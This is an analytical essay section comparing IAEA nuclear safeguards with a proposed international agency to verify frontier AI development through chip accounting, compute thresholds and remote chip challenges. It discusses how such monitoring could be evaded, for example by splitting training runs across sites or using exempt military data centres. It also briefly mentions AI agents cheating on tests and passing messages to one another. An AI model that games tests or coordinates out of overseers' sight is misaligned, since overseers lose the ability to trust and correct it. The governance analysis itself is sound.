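IAEA inspectors check a country's figures for its nuclear material by counting and weighing items and taking samples, and they use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within about a month. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA also sought access to undeclared sites, and many countries have since agreed to give it more information and let inspectors in at short notice.

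If inspectors find a violation, the agency's board of 35 countries can demand a remedy and report the case to the UN Security Council. In 1992 inspectors found that samples from North Korea did not match what the country had declared about its plutonium, and the board referred the case the following year. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem 14 years earlier, but other governments failed to stop the programme.

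In the mid-2020s the IAEA had about 2,500 staff, roughly a third of them in safeguards. Safeguards received about €160 million a year from the regular budget and covered around 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The safeguards budget was only about twice UK AISI's, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to an AI inspectorate.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that would base their control of AI on computing power. National regulators would require developers to assess risks before a large training run and, eventually, to get approval for it. An International AI Agency would check how well countries enforced these rules and would share the benefits of AI among them. Countries that failed its checks could not import advanced AI chips. The United States and its allies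 would also run a joint public-private project to train the largest models.

The plan depends mainly on the chips. Many steps in making them rely on one to three companies worldwide, whereas sensitive, export-controlled nuclear goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. The largest training runs also need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide. Belfield cites a projection that a run in 2030 could use five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people.

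The next table compares the nuclear steps with what an AI inspector could do.

| Nuclear step | AI equivalent | What inspectors could check today | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare sites and material | Declare large data centres and training runs | Very large sites, from satellite images and power use | A run spread over many ordinary sites |
| Balance the accounts | Track advanced chips from factory to data centre | Chips at sites that admit inspectors | Smuggled chips and copies of a model |
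| Inspect | Find out what the chips are doing | Records and staff accounts, if the company cooperates | Every computation, without exposing secrets |
| Refer to the Security Council | The same | Little beyond publishing the findings | Enforcement against a country with a veto |

Declarations would work best for the largest training runs. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. About 32,000 of them could reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 calculations in 90 days, using roughly 45 megawatts. A single site that large would be easy to detect from satellite images or through its electricity company. If a developer split the run over 20 sites, each would need only 1,600 chips and about two megawatts, although coordinating them would slow the training.

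Better methods would also make training runs easier to hide. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, the same result would take about 3,600 chips after two years. Belfield acknowledges that big advances in algorithms, or in training across separate sites, would weaken his case. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, which would bring more companies and data centres under inspection each time.

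Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers. Plutonium has to be measured, and at a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. But the dangerous product is the trained model, which chips produce much as a reactor produces plutonium. Someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it could with plutonium.

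Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, which would answer late if they were busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors would learn only whether a chip was in use. If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips, checking 300 at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But the method works only if the inspectors' list of chips is complete, because they could not sample chips missing from it.

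*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside chips, two attach separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The researchers expect that countries could eventually combine these methods to check each other's large-scale AI work without exposing secrets, but many of the tools have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. Inspectors could start interviewing staff much sooner, if a government let its citizens talk freely to foreigners.

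None of this would show whether a model was safe. An inspector who confirmed that OpenAI had declared every training run would not have learned that its agents were cheating on a test and passing messages to one another. The agency would need staff to test models as well as count chips, and the testers would need the deep access to companies that even national institutes often lack.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the comparison. The United States and China are home to the leading developers, and each can veto action by the Security Council. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept only voluntary inspections, but an AI agency would have to begin with the two countries furthest ahead. Belfield's threat to withhold chips would have little effect on the United States, which already controls much of the supply, and its effect on China may be shrinking. According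 to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind.

Governments could still use parts of the plan. The United States and China could exchange lists of very large data centres, agree on how to count chips, and let each other's experts try the monitoring equipment at one site in each country. These steps would not catch a determined cheat, but in the first version of the racing example, modest evidence would be enough if each side already thought there was a nearly 50% chance that the other would hold back.

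### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer to inspect, but their people use the same models and face the same attacks. At the Geneva dialogue, Song Haitao of the UN panel said that developing countries generally lacked the capacity to evaluate models, audit their security and set standards, and that agents were widening the gap (Wang and Chen, Xinhua, 2026). He thought open-source AI could help because countries can adapt it to local needs.

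These countries first need to know which models run in their hospitals, banks and government offices, whom to call when one fails, and how to keep services going without it. They also need enough expertise to read a foreign test report and see what it left out. They do not need to copy UK AISI. Indonesia and Malaysia could block Grok without examining its weights, because anyone could see the harmful images. Waiting for visible harm will work much less well when the problem is a hidden security flaw.

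Governments could get much of the expertise they need by sharing testing. If 20 countries split the cost of the 44 testers in the earlier staffing estimate, each would pay $880,000 a year. Each country could then employ a few people of its own to check how a model behaves in local languages and services. In 2025 the network of testing institutes tested models in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu, and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. A government that relied on English-language results could therefore overestimate a model's safety.

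The institutes would need to agree on methods first. DeepSeek and CAISI gave very different estimates of how far the same model trailed its American rivals, and a small country could not have told which estimate was more accurate. Qiao and colleagues recommend that countries set common test conditions and run joint evaluations before accepting each other's results. Developers may also refuse to give an unreleased model to a group of 20 governments. One or two trusted institutes could run the most sensitive tests and share their conclusions, but the other institutes would have to rely on those conclusions.

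A country with no frontier AI company has less reason to hide failures, so it could be a more credible host for joint tests or a neutral place to report incidents.

### Sovereignty, secrecy, power and delay

The Trump administration is unlikely to let an international agency decide what American companies may build. Belfield's plan would let national governments regulate their own companies, with the agency checking the governments' work. The IAEA likewise depends on consent, and many countries accepted its inspectors partly to get access to nuclear technology. But the United States and China already have AI technology, so they would accept inspections only if they feared each other's AI more than they feared the inspectors.

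Secrecy is a harder problem, because an inspector who could copy weights or watch a military project would be a valuable spy, and other spies would try to hack the agency. Belfield writes that in 2024 no AI company had security likely to stop criminal gangs or insiders, let alone a capable state. Inspectors could reduce the risk by using seals, chip counts and challenges that reveal only whether a chip is busy, but they would learn less about what the chips were doing. Governments might exempt military data centres entirely, but a developer could then move a forbidden project into one.

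Some critics fear the agency more than the companies, because whoever decides which countries may buy advanced chips could keep poorer ones dependent or punish political opponents. Belfield argues that a joint American and allied project would be more legitimate than one run by technology companies or a single country. China would probably see such a project as an attempt to shut it out, and an agency linked to the project would look like its enforcer. It would be safer to keep the agency separate from the project, so that nobody who inspects a model has a share in building one. Countries without chips or frontier companies should also have a say in how the inspectors work.

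Even a successful treaty could take effect late. The Chemical Weapons Convention took years to negotiate, opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect only in April 1997. At METR's rate, the time horizon would double about 12 times between those two dates. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades, though he thinks each step could build on the last. Regular reviews like the Montreal Protocol's would at least let countries update the limits afterwards.

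Governments can take the first steps without a treaty. They can name a duty officer for AI incidents, agree on what each alert should contain, and practise sending one. If Washington and Beijing staff the channel they have announced, they could test it before Trump and Xi's next planned meeting, in Miami in mid-December.
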